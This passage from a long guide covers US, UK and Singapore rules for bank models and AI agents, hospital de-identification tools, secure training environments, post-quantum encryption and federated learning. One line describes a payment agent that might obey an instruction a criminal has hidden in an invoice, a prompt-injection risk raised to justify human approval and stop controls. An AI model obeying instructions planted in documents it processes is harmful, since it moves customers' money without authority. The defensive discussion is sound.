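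The agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences from using models. This definition is narrower than the full range of harm a model can do. If a fraud model keeps declining the cards of people who have recently moved house, it mostly harms the customers and might barely affect the bank's accounts.

A bank following the guidance would work out how much attention each model deserves in roughly this way:

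1. Judge the model's inherent risk, which rises with its complexity, the number and importance of its assumptions, and problems with its data.
2. Judge its exposure, meaning how much the bank's decisions depend on it. For the fraud model, one measure would be the value of the payments it scores.
3. Judge its purpose. The agencies generally regard models that help a bank to meet regulations or manage its financial risks as riskier than others.
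4. Combine exposure and purpose into materiality, and read the inherent risk in that light.

An immaterial model may only need to be listed and monitored for changes. A material one needs much closer oversight, including "effective challenge", which is criticism from experts independent of the developers and with enough standing to get things changed. Validation normally comes before first use. The agencies also look at models together, because several may rely on the same data or assumptions and fail at the same time.

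The agencies state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". They add in a footnote that they may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. Under an OCC regulation, reproduced on the legal reference site CustomsMobile, examiners can't criticise a bank for "violating" guidance, but they may cite guidance as an example of safe and sound practice.

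Another footnote excludes agentic and generative AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". For these and anything else outside the guidance, the agencies expect a bank to determine suitable controls through its own risk management and governance. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains that this means relying on the bank's broader practices. The guidance still covers other AI, including ordinary machine-learning models.

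The footnote does not define either excluded term, and some systems will be hard to classify. Suppose the bank's fraud model uses a language model to turn shop descriptions into numbers, and a conventional statistical model then calculates the score. The statistical model is covered, but it is arguable whether the language model is. It is sensible to validate the whole system, because an error in the language model's output will affect the score either way.

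In April the agencies promised to ask banks "in the near future" for information about their use of AI, including the excluded kinds. They had not yet done so when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) in July.

### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*, which gives its bank examiners a framework that covers much of what SR 26-2 leaves out.

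Citing an executive order from the autumn of 2026, the OCC uses "super intelligence" in the title to mean the technologies that US law had until then called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and growing capabilities. The term does not imply that banks' systems are more intelligent than people. The legal definition of AI includes systems that only make predictions, so an ordinary fraud model counts as super intelligence. The OCC notes, however, that the framework applies more to generative and agentic systems, because its model guidance already covers the others.

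The framework has 16 components, which the OCC groups into six pillars. The last column below shows how they apply to an imaginary agent that reads suppliers' invoices and pays them from the accounts of the bank's business customers.

| Pillar | What examiners consider | For the payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the bank permits | It may pay existing suppliers but not add new ones |
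| Risk | What follows if an output or action is unfit for its purpose | Money goes to the wrong account, perhaps for good |
| Control | What could prevent unauthorised or unsafe actions | A person approves any payment above a set amount |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | A named executive answers for the agent |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain a failure and keep working | Staff can stop the agent and pay invoices by hand |
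| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | The bank keeps the results of regular tests of the stop control |

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes the components in more detail. Under data governance, for example, a bank may consider the data a system creates in prompts, outputs and logs as well as the data it receives. Under cybersecurity, a bank may treat everything an agent has permission to do as something an attacker could exploit.

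The OCC distinguishes between a human in the loop, who reviews and approves an action before it happens, and a human on the loop, who watches the system and can intervene. The second form of control is much weaker for payments, because the person watching may see a mistake only after the money has left.

The framework also grades risk differently from SR 26-2, under which complexity raises a model's inherent risk. In the framework, the grade may depend on the possible consequences, how much authority the bank has handed over, and how closely people oversee the system, rather than on how advanced the technology is. The OCC gives the example of a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. Such an agent would probably not count as a "model" under SR 26-2.

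This seems the better approach for agents, because a ten-line program with access to a payment system can lose more money than a large language model that suggests wording for internal memos.

The OCC's framework sets no expectations for banks and does not require them to treat AI as a separate category of risk. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. But Morrison Foerster's lawyers note that it offers insight into what examiners may consider. A bank that uses an AI agent would therefore be unwise to ignore it.

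### Room to adapt, or uncertainty about criticism

The favourable view is that this arrangement gives banks the freedom they need. Rules written for the agents of 2026 might not suit those of 2027, and the 2011 guidance showed that a detailed text can become a checklist. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely, even though recent federal guidance did not set rules for AI.

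The less favourable view is that banks still have to manage the risks but have little idea how examiners will judge the result. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* suggests testing whether a bank can name the individual accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that rapid progress makes definitive guidance impractical but maintains that banks must still confront the risks.

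Bank examiners had begun asking about AI during routine inspections by June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that regulators were stepping up their efforts to contain AI risks, citing six people familiar with the matter. State examiners, whose agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own guide to inspecting AI, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

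What examiners can do about a weakness depends largely on the August rule, which took effect on 2 November 2026, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). As set out in the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), it creates three main levels of response:

- **Enforcement action for an unsafe or unsound practice.** The practice must depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. It must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition already, or be likely to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund.
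- **A matter requiring attention**, which is a formal criticism that the bank must correct. The test is similar, but harm need only be reasonably foreseeable. An actual violation of a banking law is also enough.
- **A supervisory observation**, which is informal. The bank decides whether to do anything about it.

Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026) notes that the Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance.

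The OCC and FDIC say that whether a security weakness reaches the upper levels depends on how severe and how likely the financial harm is, and on whether other controls compensate. Their example is operating systems that no longer receive security updates, which attackers commonly exploit and which other controls may not readily offset. An old server that holds the bank's training data would fit that description.

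The test is harder to apply to an agent, because there may be no generally accepted standard of prudence for something so new. Some commenters asked the agencies to clarify the standard for novel activities, and another asked for a safe harbour, a set of conditions under which a bank could presume it was acting prudently. The agencies declined to provide a list or a bright-line rule, and left examiners to judge based on objective facts and sound reasoning. They do not require banks to adopt best practices, but they reserve the right to find a widespread practice imprudent, so a bank can't rely on doing what its competitors do.

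Both views are partly right. Formal criticism has become harder to issue, and *Safety and soundness rule puts nonmaterial risk onus on banks* (Sanneh, 2026) describes this as shifting responsibility to the banks. But the new limits cover when examiners may criticise a bank, not how the bank can run an agent safely. They may also last only as long as the current policy. The Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat has urged regulators to drop the limits because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. State attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach to the agencies that left agentic AI outside their guidance, as Pape reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). A bank that records its reasons for each control now can show them to examiners whether or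 not the policy changes.

### The United Kingdom and Singapore

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks' financial soundness, set out its expectations on model risk in a 2023 statement, SS1/23. Since May 2024, the statement has applied to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Its definition of a model is wider than the American one because it includes qualitative outputs, and it does not exclude generative AI. The regulator expects each bank to make a named senior manager responsible for model risk and to assess itself against the statement's principles every year. The OCC, by contrast, does not ask banks to assess themselves against its framework.

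The Financial Conduct Authority, which protects UK consumers, relies on its existing rules rather than special ones for AI. A parliamentary committee criticised this "wait-and-see" approach in January 2026 and asked for practical guidance by the end of the year.

In November 2025, Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions that expressly cover generative AI and agents. Each institution would list its AI uses and grade them by impact, complexity and how much it depends on the AI. The authority's guidelines are not law, but how well a firm follows them can affect the authority's view of its risk, so they carry more weight than SR 26-2. A bank operating in all three countries could reasonably use the Singapore proposal as its common starting point for agents.

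### The fraud model and the payment agent

Suppose the bank with the fraud model is a national bank with $80 billion in assets, $8 billion in capital, and a subsidiary in Frankfurt. It now wants to introduce the payment agent too.

The bank's security duties are nearly the same for both projects, whether the software produces a score or a payment. It has to control access, test its defences and keep logs. The US security standards cover the customer information each system uses, and DORA covers whatever the Frankfurt subsidiary runs. Part 500 does not apply to the bank itself.

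The guidance on models treats the two differently. The fraud model uses statistical methods to turn transactions into a probability, and the bank has well over $30 billion in assets, so SR 26-2 fits the model closely. The bank can also measure how well the model works by comparing last month's scores with the payments customers later reported as fraudulent and counting the misses and false alarms. It can then set an error level at which it will retrain the model. In Europe, the AI Act's exclusion for fraud detection keeps the model off the list of high-risk uses.

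The agent falls outside SR 26-2 because it takes actions. Its performance is also harder to reduce to one number, since it might read 10,000 invoices correctly and then follow an instruction that a criminal has hidden in the next one. The worst action it has permission to take matters more than its average accuracy, so the OCC's questions about purpose, reversibility and human approval suit it better than comparing scores with outcomes.

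The difference in treatment therefore has some logic, but it does not mean that regulators consider the agent safer. The agencies said they excluded agents because they are new. This agent would probably rank above the fraud model under the OCC's own grading, so it may need more control even though it gets less formal guidance.

If the agent failed, the bank might face little formal criticism. If the agent can start 50 payments a minute of up to $2,000 each, an hour of unnoticed errors could cost $6 million. That would be a disaster for some customers, but it is only 0.075% of the bank's capital, and an examiner might well conclude that it did not materially harm the bank's financial condition. This is not certain, because the OCC and FDIC lower the threshold as a bank's risk rises and may look at a single business line in a large bank. If the threshold is not met and the bank has broken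 no banking law, the examiner may be able to make only an informal observation. The bank should therefore set the agent's limits by what it and its customers can afford to lose, not by what an examiner would criticise.

The distinction between the two systems can also change. If the bank later lets the fraud model freeze accounts and return payments without anyone's approval, the model will be taking actions, even though its statistics are the same. SR 26-2 does not specify whether that makes it agentic. The bank should keep validating the score as a model and assess the new powers as it would an agent's.

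## Preparing the data and building the training environment

Before they build anything, the hospital group and the bank have to decide which version of their records to train on. Identified records are the originals. De-identified records are the originals with the details that point to a person removed or blurred. Synthetic records describe people who don't exist and come from a model trained on real records. A leak of de-identified or synthetic records usually does less harm, but a model learns less from them.

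### HIPAA's two routes to de-identified data

The hospital group can use either Safe Harbor or expert determination to de-identify its notes so that HIPAA no longer covers them. HHS's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) explains both methods.

Safe Harbor lists 18 kinds of identifier that the hospital group would have to delete, including names, phone numbers, record numbers, most address details, ages above 89 and every part of a date except the year. The list covers identifiers of patients' relatives, employers and household members as well as those of the patients. Its last item is any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. The group must also have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify someone.

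Losing the dates is probably the biggest drawback. The deterioration predictor relies on changes over time, such as a fall in a patient's blood pressure over three hours. The group can preserve these by replacing each timestamp with the hours since admission, but the model can then no longer learn that wards fill up in the flu season. The summariser is affected more because dates are part of what a good summary reports, and a model trained on notes without them may learn to leave them out.

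Expert determination is more flexible. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must find that the risk of identification is "very small" and document why. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the rule sets no number for "very small", and the expert needs no particular degree. An expert might let the group keep exact dates if only ten people can open the data, in a system where everything is checked before it leaves. The group must pay the expert and allow time for the review, and it needs a new opinion if it later shares the data more widely.

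HIPAA also has an intermediate category, the limited data set, which keeps dates and towns but drops names and other direct identifiers. The group may use it for research under a written agreement, but the data remain protected health information.

US financial privacy rules have no comparable checklist. They don't cover "blind" data that contain no names, addresses or account numbers, which is a weak test for card payments. In 2015, de Montjoye and colleagues studied three months of card records from 1.1 million people and found that the shop and day of four purchases were enough to single out 90% of them. The bank should therefore keep treating the transactions as regulated data even after it replaces card numbers with codes.

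### What de-identification tools leave behind

It is impractical to remove identifiers from a million notes by hand. If each note contains three identifiers, such as a name, a date and a phone number, a tool that finds 99% of them will remove 2.97 million and miss 30,000. If those 30,000 are all in different notes, 3% of the notes will still contain an identifier.

Three identifiers per note may be far too low an estimate. In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, Burkin (2026) tested an open-source tool on two collections of hospital text. The short nursing notes averaged fewer than one identifier each, but the discharge summaries averaged about 59. At that rate, a tool that finds 99% of identifiers would miss about 590,000 in a million summaries.

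Burkin's tool combines fixed patterns, a smaller model that finds names in clinical text, and a language model. It ran on one workstation with a single graphics card. If any part fails, the tool returns nothing, so nobody mistakes a half-cleaned note for a clean one. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) compared eight language models with older tools on 100 notes from a children's cancer service in Texas. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025) compared tools on public discharge summaries and 204 private referral letters.

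| Tool | Text | Identifiers it found | Removals that were correct | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burkin's tool, set to miss as little as possible | Nursing notes | 98.9% | about 54% | Burkin |
| The same tool, set to remove less | Nursing notes | 96.5% | 83.2% | Burkin |
| OpenMed PII, a purpose-built model | Children's cancer notes | 80.1% | 69.4% | Palacios and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general language model | Children's cancer notes | 96.0% | 88.3% | Palacios and colleagues |
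| ClinicalBERT, a smaller clinical model | Public discharge summaries | 95% | 89% | Aghakasiri and colleagues |
| ClinicalBERT | Referral letters | 93% | 20% | Aghakasiri and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3, a general language model | Public discharge summaries | 94% | 73% | Aghakasiri and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 | Referral letters | 99% | 75% | Aghakasiri and colleagues |

The studies count differently, so rows from different studies are not directly comparable. Within each study, though, the same tool can behave very differently on different text. ClinicalBERT had already learned from the database that the public summaries come from, which probably inflated its results on them. On the letters, four out of five words it removed were not identifiers. This is partly because the researchers chose not to count doctors' and clinics' details as identifiers, but over-removal is a real problem. If a tool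 deletes a drug name because it looks like a surname, it changes the medical content of the note, and the summariser will learn from the damaged version.

The percentages also depend on people having marked every identifier correctly, so a vendor's 99% may well leave out identifiers that nobody noticed. In the Texas notes, the language models removed 414 items that the annotators had left unmarked, mostly local terms such as "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital, or the names of buildings. An expert reviewed 49 of them and judged all 49 to be genuine identifiers. When the team re-marked the ten notes with the most disagreement, the share of identifiers that Sonnet 4.6 found with an ordinary HIPAA prompt fell from 97.2% to 84.7%. The drop across all 100 notes would be smaller, because these ten were the worst.

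Details left in a dataset after names and addresses are removed can identify a person when combined. Palacios and colleagues cite an older study of Washington State hospital discharge data that contained no names or addresses. The study matched 35 of 81 people named in news reports to their records.

The easiest improvement was to tell the model which kinds of identifier the hospital used. When the Texas team added four local kinds to the prompt, such as pager numbers and building names, the number of local identifiers the model missed fell from 61 to 13. The team had found those categories in the same 100 notes, so the gain on new notes may be smaller. Extra rounds of checking helped much less. None of the 14 more elaborate setups in the Texas study had a better overall score than a single pass, and when Burkin asked the language model to verify its own findings, it rejected about a quarter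 of the true identifiers.

For the hospital group, this suggests listing its own abbreviations, building names and number formats, running the tool, and then having people read a random sample of notes to count the identifying details the tool missed. The group can also replace the details the tool finds with realistic fakes instead of blanks, so that a reader can't easily tell the invented names from the few real ones left.

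HIPAA's Safe Harbor method sets no acceptable miss rate for identifiers, so a tool that finds 99% of them doesn't automatically meet it. Expert determination is probably easier to defend for free text, because the expert can include the missed identifiers in the risk assessment. With either method, the de-identified notes should stay in the secure environment.

### Synthetic records

Synthetic records can still reveal information about real people, even though no row belongs to a real person, because the generator learned from real records and can reproduce some of what it learned. In *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* (2022), Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso tried to tell from the synthetic output whether a generator had learned from a particular person's record, a test called membership inference that is much like the EDPB's John Smith test. They concluded that synthetic data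 offered no better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than older anonymisation methods, and that the trade-off was harder to predict.

Vendors often check synthetic data by measuring how close each record is to the nearest real one. *The DCR Delusion* (Yao et al., 2025) found that datasets could pass this kind of check and still be vulnerable to membership inference. *The Canary's Echo* (Meeus et al., 2025) showed that text generated by a language model can also reveal which documents the model was trained on.

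People with unusual records are typically the most exposed, but their records may also be the most important for training the deterioration predictor. A generator that smooths out these records protects the patients but makes the predictor worse.

Synthetic records are more useful for building and testing software. The group's engineers can write the whole data pipeline using a few thousand synthetic patient records, then run it on the real notes inside the secure environment, so fewer people need to see a real note. The synthetic records can be crude for this purpose, and the safest ones come from hand-written rules and use no patient data.

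The group might therefore train the predictor on coded measurements timed in hours since admission, and the summariser on notes that have fake names but keep as much of the original wording as the expert allows. The bank would use coded transactions. All three datasets remain sensitive enough to need a secure environment.

### Building the environment step by step

*Baseline Security Controls*, from the research organisation RAND, lists controls for each stage of an AI project, with a reason for each, and covers most of the steps below. The reasons are plausible explanations, not measurements of how much each control helps. The group should finish all eight steps before it copies the first note.

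1. **Named users and multi-factor login.** Nobody shares an account, and a stolen password alone is not enough to get in. Permissions depend on the job. Someone who starts training runs may have no need to read notes.
2. **A separate network segment.** The training machines sit behind their own firewall, so malware on a reception desk's computer can't reach them.
3. **No open internet.** The block has to work in both directions. Teams tend to think about intruders coming in, but stolen data leave through outgoing connections.
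4. **Vetted software mirrors.** Data scientists constantly install free software packages, and they can't download them from a closed network. The group therefore keeps an internal copy of approved packages, which staff check before they let them in.
5. **Encryption.** The group encrypts disks, backups and network links, and keeps the keys in a separate system. Ordinary encryption does not cover data while a processor is working on them, which is the gap that confidential computing tries to close with special hardware.
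6. **Logs.** The environment sends its access logs to storage where even its own administrators can't change them.
7. **Separate development and live systems.** Engineers test changes on invented records. The account that runs the live predictor can read today's ward data but not the training set.
8. **A single checked exit.** Every table, chart, program and model leaves through one place, where a reviewer approves or refuses it. Trained models need tests of their own at this point.

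The third step now cuts data scientists off from online AI coding assistants, a drawback it did not have a few years ago. Burkin's project used one of these assistants without giving it any notes. The assistant worked through a program that returned only counts and rates, while Burkin read the tool's mistakes locally and described them to the assistant with made-up examples. A later audit of the session logs found no note text. During the study, though, the main safeguards were the assistant's instructions and the program's limited output, and a technical block was added only afterwards. A hospital should have the block from the first day, or install an assistant inside the environment.

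### Two leaks and the controls that would have stopped them

In 2010, patient records from NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital appeared in internet search engines. A Columbia University doctor who built software for both institutions had a personally owned server containing hospital data on their shared network. When the doctor tried to take the server out of service, the lack of proper technical safeguards exposed the records of about 6,800 people, including their vital signs, medications and test results. The institutions learned of the exposure when someone found a deceased partner's records online. They paid HHS $4.8 million in 2014 to settle the case.

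Nobody attacked that server. A rule confining patient data to the closed environment would have helped, but the doctor might have ignored it. The network segment and checked exit together would have worked even then, because the doctor would have had no way to copy the data to a personal machine. If a copy had still got out, blocking incoming connections would have kept search engines from reaching it.

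The second case was an attack on the US bank Capital One in 2019. An outsider used a badly configured firewall to obtain the credentials of one of the bank's cloud accounts, which could list and read many storage folders. The intruder copied data on about 106 million people, much of it from credit card applications going back to 2005. The OCC fined the bank $80 million in 2020.

Capital One had encrypted the data, but the stolen credentials also let the intruder decrypt it. Limiting the account to the few folders its job required and blocking storage requests from outside the bank's network would have prevented most of the damage. Keeping data for less time would also have left less to steal. However, the bank had replaced most Social Security numbers and account numbers with codes and kept the means of reversing them elsewhere, and those fields stayed protected. This is good evidence for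 doing the same with the fraud model's training data.

### The Five Safes and the EU health data law

Secure environments for research are older than the current wave of AI, and almost all of them follow a framework called the Five Safes, which began at the UK's Office for National Statistics. It consists of five questions, which the hospital group could answer like this:

- **Safe projects:** is this a proper use of the data? A committee has approved the predictor and the summariser, and nothing else.
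- **Safe people:** will the users behave responsibly? Each has had training and signed an agreement.
- **Safe data:** how much could the data reveal? The notes contain fake names and some leftover real ones.
- **Safe settings:** does the system prevent misuse? The eight steps are in place.
- **Safe outputs:** could what leaves identify anyone? A reviewer checks it first.

The group should consider the answers together. Its data are only moderately safe, so the settings and outputs must compensate. If it published the notes on the internet, the other four safeguards would offer almost no protection, and the data would have to be nearly perfectly anonymous.

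The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that entered into force in March 2025, turns much of this into law for people who want to reuse health data from other organisations. An applicant asks a public body for a permit. Training and testing AI is one of the permitted purposes, and setting insurance premiums is a forbidden one. The applicant then works on the data inside a secure processing environment, which must:

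- admit only the people named in the permit, each with a unique identity;
- show them only the data that the permit covers;
- use current technology to reduce the risk that anyone reads, copies, changes or removes data without authority;
- keep logs of access and activity for at least a year.

Users may download only non-personal data. They can therefore take out a model trained in such an environment only if it counts as anonymous, which means it must meet the EDPB's two demanding conditions for models. Most of these rules apply from March 2029, and the Commission has until March 2027 to settle the technical requirements. A hospital in Dublin does not need one of these permits to train a model on its own patients' notes, although the GDPR still applies. It would need one to add records from hospitals elsewhere in the EU through this system.

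### What the restrictions cost researchers

Secure environments were developed for statisticians who ran a regression and took away a table. In 2022, Kavianpour and colleagues reported on interviews with 22 operators in the UK and abroad, out of 73 they had contacted. The operators' support for classical statistics was mature, but they were less ready for people who wanted to develop AI, handle very large datasets, or bring material in and out quickly. The findings are dated, as the field has had four years to improve, but they probably don't understate how prepared operators were at the time, because those who agreed to talk may have been the better organised ones.

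*A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models* (Preen and Smith, 2025) draws a more specific complaint from the same study. Researchers can already train models in these environments, but the staff who check outputs lack the knowledge and tools to judge a model. If the model then can't leave, nobody outside can reproduce the result, and reproducibility is a basic requirement of science. The effect on a hospital is more direct, because its nurses can't get warnings from a predictor that has to stay in the environment.

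The hospital group can avoid some of this by agreeing with the reviewers, before training starts, what they will test at the exit and how long they will take. It should also count the delay as a risk, because if it takes three weeks to get a software package approved, people will start looking for ways round the environment. The doctor's server in New York is an example of the workarounds they may find.

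### Where to host it

The environment can run on the group's own machines, in a commercial cloud, or on machines that have no outside connection at all.

| | Own machines | Cloud | Disconnected machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | High at the start, then power and staff | Low at the start, then by the hour | As for own machines, plus manual work for every transfer |
| **Access to AI chips** | Whatever the group bought, until it buys more | Large numbers for short periods, if available | The same as for own machines |
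| **Typical points of failure** | Theft, fire, late updates, too few specialists | A wrong setting, stolen administrator credentials, an outage at the provider | Very late updates, infected USB drives, loss of the only site |
| **Suits** | Steady work on a modest scale | Occasional large training runs | Data whose exposure would be catastrophic |

Whether buying or renting costs less depends mostly on how much the group uses the server. Suppose a server with eight AI chips costs $300,000 to buy and $60,000 a year to run, and renting the same capacity costs $25 an hour. Over three years, buying costs $480,000, or $160,000 a year, which would pay for 6,400 rented hours. Buying makes financial sense only if the group expects to use the server more than about 73% of the time. Real prices change quickly, but a hospital that retrains two models every few months is likely to use a server far less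 than that.

Small jobs may not need such a server. Burkin's workstation, which had a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, ran the language model on each nursing note in about 0.4 seconds, so it could process a million short notes in under five days. Palacios and colleagues instead used models in Amazon's cloud, under a business associate agreement that barred the provider from keeping their text or training on it. Both arrangements are defensible, but the first relies on the hospital's staff to keep one machine secure, while the second relies on a contract and correct settings.

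RAND lists separate security measures for cloud and on-premises systems. The cloud list mainly covers permissions, monitoring and network settings. The on-premises list adds badges, guards, cameras and the destruction of old disks, which a cloud customer largely leaves to the provider. Disconnecting machines from outside networks prevents most remote attacks, but it doesn't protect against a careless or dishonest insider. It also makes the machines harder to update, so they stay vulnerable to any attack that does get in. For the hospital group, a closed section of a commercial cloud is probably the best choice, provided that someone who knows that cloud well configures it.

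### Encrypted records after the December 2026 announcements

The group relies on encryption wherever the data are, and some of the encryption now in use has turned out to be weaker than people thought. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government, but they are withholding their methods and did not name the algorithms. They describe the findings as no immediate threat to the public.

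Three US agencies had already referred to the discoveries on 2 December. Their joint statement, which the National Security Agency (NSA) published, describes no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA and its partners still want industry to upgrade quickly, and they list financial services and healthcare among the sectors responsible for providing secure services. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but thought businesses should move quickly anyway. The companies' statement, released two days after that article, confirms weaknesses but gives no sign that anyone can read a hospital's encrypted records today.

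The recommended remedy is post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies say the new US standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. Anthropic also published research in late November on lattices, the kind of mathematics behind some of those standards, but the companies say the two sets of findings are unrelated. On 3 December, after assessing the published results, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to speed up their planned moves, starting with high-risk and critical systems.

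The post-quantum standards replace public-key methods such as RSA, which let two computers agree on a key, protect stored keys, and sign software so that others can check where it came from. A hospital normally encrypts stored files with a symmetric cipher, usually AES, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. Moving to the new standards therefore leaves the AES encryption on a disk in place. AI has also been used to study AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described a new attack in July, but it was on a deliberately weakened version of AES and affected no system in use.

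Stored records are a special case because they stay sensitive for so long. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a rule of thumb for judging this risk. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years the organisation needs to change its encryption, and *z* the years until someone can break the current encryption. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some data will become readable while they are still sensitive. A young patient's psychiatric notes, for example, might need to stay secret for 50 years. If changing the encryption took three years, the current encryption would have to last 53 years. Nobody has published a reliable value for *z*, but few people would now count on it being that high.

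A sensible plan for the hospital group or the bank would be:

1. **Make an inventory.** The NSA gave this advice to operators of national security systems, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Urge Post-Quantum Shift as AI Advances Affect Cryptography* (2026), and it suits anyone. For each place where the data are stored or travel, record the algorithm, the key length, who controls it and how long the data must stay secret.
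2. **Rank the entries.** Connections that carry whole training sets or backups between sites come first, because an eavesdropper can record them now. A link that carries only today's server temperatures can wait.
3. **Ask suppliers for dates.** Eight companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, backed the faster move in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). They did not promise customers a date there. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.
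4. **Replace, and protect stored keys again.** Where public-key encryption guards the key to an archive, the group has to protect that key with a new method as well. For systems that can't yet change, the NSA's guidance suggests that larger versions of established methods, such as RSA with 3,072-bit keys, may serve as a stopgap.
5. **Make the next change easier.** Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, argues that the ability to swap algorithms is a better measure of readiness than faith in any one of them. Anthropic itself said that its lattice results lower its long-term confidence in part of that mathematics, so a hospital may have to do this twice.

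Most of the official deadlines do not apply to the bank. A June 2026 executive order gives US federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. NIST (2026) describes the timelines in an October report that can help other organisations plan. The bank's Frankfurt subsidiary has a firmer duty, because DORA's technical standards require its encryption policy to allow for changes in response to new ways of breaking encryption.

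These measures don't protect a copy that somebody has already taken. If an eavesdropper recorded last year's transfer of a million notes to the cloud, new encryption on the same link won't make that recording harder to read. The group can only limit further exposure by sending fewer notes, stripping identifiers before the transfer instead of after, and deleting extracts that no one needs.

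## Training when the data must stay where they are

Training a model without first gathering the records in one place avoids a transfer that an eavesdropper could record. The more common reason to train this way is that several institutions want a shared model but can't pool their data.

Hospitals tend to want this because each has too few cases. Ding, Knoll and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation*, report that half of Europe's children's cancer centres give radiotherapy to fewer than 25 children a year. Banks have plenty of transactions, but each sees only its own part of a crime. Panth and Nigam (2026), in *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection*, argue for detection across institutions because a money launderer can split one large transfer into hundreds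 of small payments across a dozen banks without any single bank noticing anything odd.

### When institutions can't pool records

Privacy laws and institutional policies restrict or prohibit collecting health records in one place, especially across borders (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2026, *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*). Contracts and ethics approvals may also limit the data to one site, and competing banks may refuse to share customer records with each other.

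Project teams sometimes assume, without checking, that pooling data is illegal. Consent is only one of the GDPR's six legal grounds for using personal data, and the regulation's preamble recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest, although Panth and Nigam state that the GDPR forbids banks to share identifiable data without explicit consent. In Singapore, which has its own privacy law, five banks have begun pooling transaction data so that AI can find scam patterns that one bank might miss, as PYMNTS reported in November in *Singapore Steps Up Use of AI to Combat Fraud* (2026).

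Institutions that cannot pool their records have two main technical options. They can use federated learning, in which the records stay where they are and the institutions exchange model updates, or confidential computing, in which the records move to a machine whose hardware hides them from its operator.

### How federated learning works

Suppose the hospital group and two other hospitals want to train a deterioration predictor together. They need a coordinating server, which holds no patient records. The training cycle, as Shi, Li and Cai (2026), in *Federated learning in cancer imaging*, describe it, goes like this:

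1. The server sends every hospital the same starting model.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records for a short time, which changes the weights.
3. Each hospital sends its new weights, or the change from the old ones, to the server. This is its update.
4. The server averages the updates into a new shared model.
5. The cycle repeats until the shared model stops improving.

The usual method for the fourth step is federated averaging, which counts a hospital more heavily if it has more records. If hospital *k* has *n*ₖ records and returns the value *w*ₖ for some weight in the model, the new shared value is:

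*w* = (*n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + … + *n*ₖ*w*ₖ) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ)

Suppose the three hospitals have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 records and return 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 for one weight in the model. The shared value is (3,000 + 600 + 800) / 10,000 = 0.44. The server does the same for every other weight.

Ding and colleagues ran this cycle between hospitals in Utrecht and Heidelberg. The hospitals' firewalls blocked a direct connection, so the team passed the weights through a cloud storage folder. They trained for 1,000 epochs (blocks of training) and exchanged weights after every five. The slower site needed 168 seconds per epoch, or about 47 hours in total. The transfers took less than 3% of the training time.

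### Hiding each participant's update

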